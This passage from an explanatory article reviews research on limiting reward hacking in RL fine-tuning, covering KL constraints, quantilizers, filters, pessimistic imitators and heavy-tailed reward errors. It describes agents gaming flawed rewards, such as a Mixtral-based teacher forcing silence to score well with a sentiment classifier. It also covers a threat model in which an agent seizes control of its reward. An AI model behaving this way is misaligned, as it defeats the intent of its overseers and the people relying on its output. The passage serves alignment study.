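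Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed rewards. One task rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize that reward fell over instead of moving along. Quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations beat the maximizers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, and they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in video pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were approximate because the networks had only samples to learn from.

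### When the base model is an imitation

All of these limits are relative to the base model. Even if the base model imitates people the developer trusts, a fine-tuned model that stays close to it may not behave like those people.

Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.001 but otherwise matches the person. KL(person||base) is about 0.001, so the base model is an excellent imitation by the usual training objective. A tuned model identical to the base model has zero KL divergence from it, but KL(tuned||person) is infinite because the tuned model gives some probability to an action the person never takes.

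Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this gap can make a KL constraint fail. Their theorem assumes an ideal base model that weighs every program that could predict a sequence, and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical standard that no computer can reach. In the theorem's scenario, the model has observed trusted people acting, and then an event that is simple to describe happens for the first time.

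Under these assumptions, for any reward level below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level while diverging only slightly from the base model. The divergence, in bits, is at most the combined length of short descriptions of the reward, the event and the desired level, plus a constant. This bound does not depend on how safe the trusted people were, how much data they supplied or how long the agent runs. The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that the agent is capable enough to find such a policy and that nearly maximal reward requires something harmful, such as seizing control of the reward.

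The proof works roughly as follows.

1. Take any program that predicts the trusted people well. Modify it to make the same predictions until the new event, and after that to predict whatever maximizes the reward.
2. If the change adds 20 bits, the modified program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
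4. After the event, the base model must give the maximizing behavior a probability of around one in a million.
5. An agent can switch to that behavior at a one-time cost of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. The base model then comes to expect the behavior, so continuing it costs almost nothing.

A maximizing strategy is a particular worry because "do whatever gets the most reward" is a short instruction, and this kind of predictor favors short programs. More data helps very little. Simple new events become rarer as the history grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

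Another experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a sentiment classifier. The untuned Mixtral model played the student and also served as the base model. The agent's total divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation could not exceed 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it could not force silence every time, but it used most of its KL budget trying. Most of the divergence from the base model came in the first few turns, as the proof would suggest. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred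 the untuned teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

A divergence of ten nats from the base model is enough for an agent to permanently adopt any behavior that the base model shows once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behavior than from the base model. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviors that an imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test whether reward maximization is itself such a behavior, because silence is simple for other reasons.

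A filter would help in some of these cases. If the base model gives the maximizing behavior a probability of one in a million, a filter that accepts 40% of its output raises this to at most 2.5 in a million. A budget of 14 nats, by contrast, lets the agent adopt the behavior every time. But a filter that accepts only one output in a million puts no limit on how often the behavior occurs. Even a lenient filter only limits the tuned model's rate to a multiple of the imitator's, and the trusted person's rate may be zero.

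Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible predictors and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three predictors give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.05 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The resulting probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set includes a correct predictor of the trusted person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the person, and filtering the imitator's outputs can raise an action's probability to at most 1/Z times the person's own.

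This works in theory, but nobody knows how to compute such an imitator at scale. It also needs people available to help, although its requests become rare over time. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a different use of pessimism, without a KL constraint. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a large negative reward as possible, so it rates unfamiliar plans as risky. When its predicted future reward falls too low, a trusted mentor takes over. They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its reward-maximizing part never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has. This agent is also an idealization that nobody can compute exactly.

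In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that such plans stop working when people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if no human would try the steps toward it. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They aim for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, and say they have no plan for the highest levels of performance.

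### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

A KL constraint can also fail when the base model is perfectly trustworthy, if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as true value plus error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target average reward, some policy reaches it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

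We can build such a model by leaving the base model almost unchanged but raising the probability of rewards above t to 10/t. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward when t is large. The table shows how far this change moves the model from the base model for two kinds of tail in the reward distribution.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL if the old chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the old chance was e^(−t) (light tail) |
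|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain in measured reward remains. In the last row, the tuned model behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time, so true value hardly changes if it is light-tailed. The tilted distribution doesn't exist in the heavy-tailed case, because Z, the base model's average of exp(r(x)/β), is infinite for every β.

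When errors in the reward are light-tailed and independent of true value, the factor exp(reward/β) splits into one part for value and one for error, so the tilt favors valuable outputs just as it would without error. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if value has no upper limit, expected value grows without limit as β goes to zero.

Filtering does not remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues also consider keeping only outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true value falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores nearly always result from one huge error. But a filter with a fixed Z still caps the harm and prevents measured reward from growing without limit. If rewards are never negative and the base model averages 2, a filter with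 Z = 0.40 can average at most 5. By contrast, the heavy-tailed construction in the last row of the table makes rewards above the threshold 10^13 times as likely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order above 1 can also prevent unlimited growth. These divergences average a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, so they penalize extreme ratios more. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio. For a filtered distribution, every order gives the same value, −log Z. Their theorem covers tails that shrink like exp(−√t), but not tails as heavy as 1/t³. In their experiments, the measured reward agreed better with a trusted reward under higher-order penalties than under KL.

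Another remedy is to correct the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with an ordinary reward model, tuning did much worse without a KL penalty than with one. The penalty was unnecessary when the reward model had been trained not to overestimate unfamiliar replies.

### Which assumptions hold for present models

A verifier's reward is 0 or 1, so it can't have a heavy tail. The failure that Kwa and colleagues describe therefore doesn't arise in most training on mathematics and code, although a verifier can still accept wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores that were mostly consistent with light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found little to exploit. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of divergence from the base model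 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and newer reward models may behave differently.

The assumption that error is independent of value is much less realistic. Suppose a reward model is accurate for very good and very bad replies but makes large errors on mediocre ones. A strict threshold will then select mediocre replies that the reward model has overrated, even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why heavy optimization against reward models lowers real quality.

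*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guarantee that needs only a correlation ρ between measured and true reward under the base model. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [ measured gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ],

where χ² is the average of π(x)/a(x) over the tuned model's outputs, minus one. For a filtered distribution this is 1/Z − 1, or 1.5 in the running example. If ρ is 0.9, the filtered distribution's true gain is at least 0.77 standard deviations. The guarantee falls to 0.46 for the tilt at β = 0.1. For a model that always gives D, χ² is 49 and the lower limit is negative, so true reward might fall.

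The assumptions Cohen and colleagues make only roughly fit current language models. Pretraining minimizes the divergence that a Bayesian predictor should minimize, but a language model does not perform Solomonoff induction, and they describe present systems as too weak to show the full failure. They also assume a KL penalty, which many recent training recipes omit, although Shenfeld and colleagues found that training can stay near the base model without one.

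Training toward a filtered distribution also does not guarantee that the model stays within that distribution's cap. Under forward KL, a model could put 5% of its probability on a behavior the base model almost never shows, and the loss would rise by only 0.05 nats. Sampling from the base model and discarding failures does guarantee the cap, but it takes many samples when few pass.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise that imposes a cap after tuning. The method starts with a model already known to be safe and caps how much more likely the tuned model can make any output than the safe model does, rejecting some samples to enforce the cap. To choose the cap, it reweights the safe model's past outputs to estimate how often the capped model would break a rule, then picks a value that keeps this risk within the user's tolerance. In a test on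 designing biological sequences, moderate caps improved the results because the model spent fewer attempts on infeasible designs. The method needs a safe starting model and a rule whose violations can be measured.
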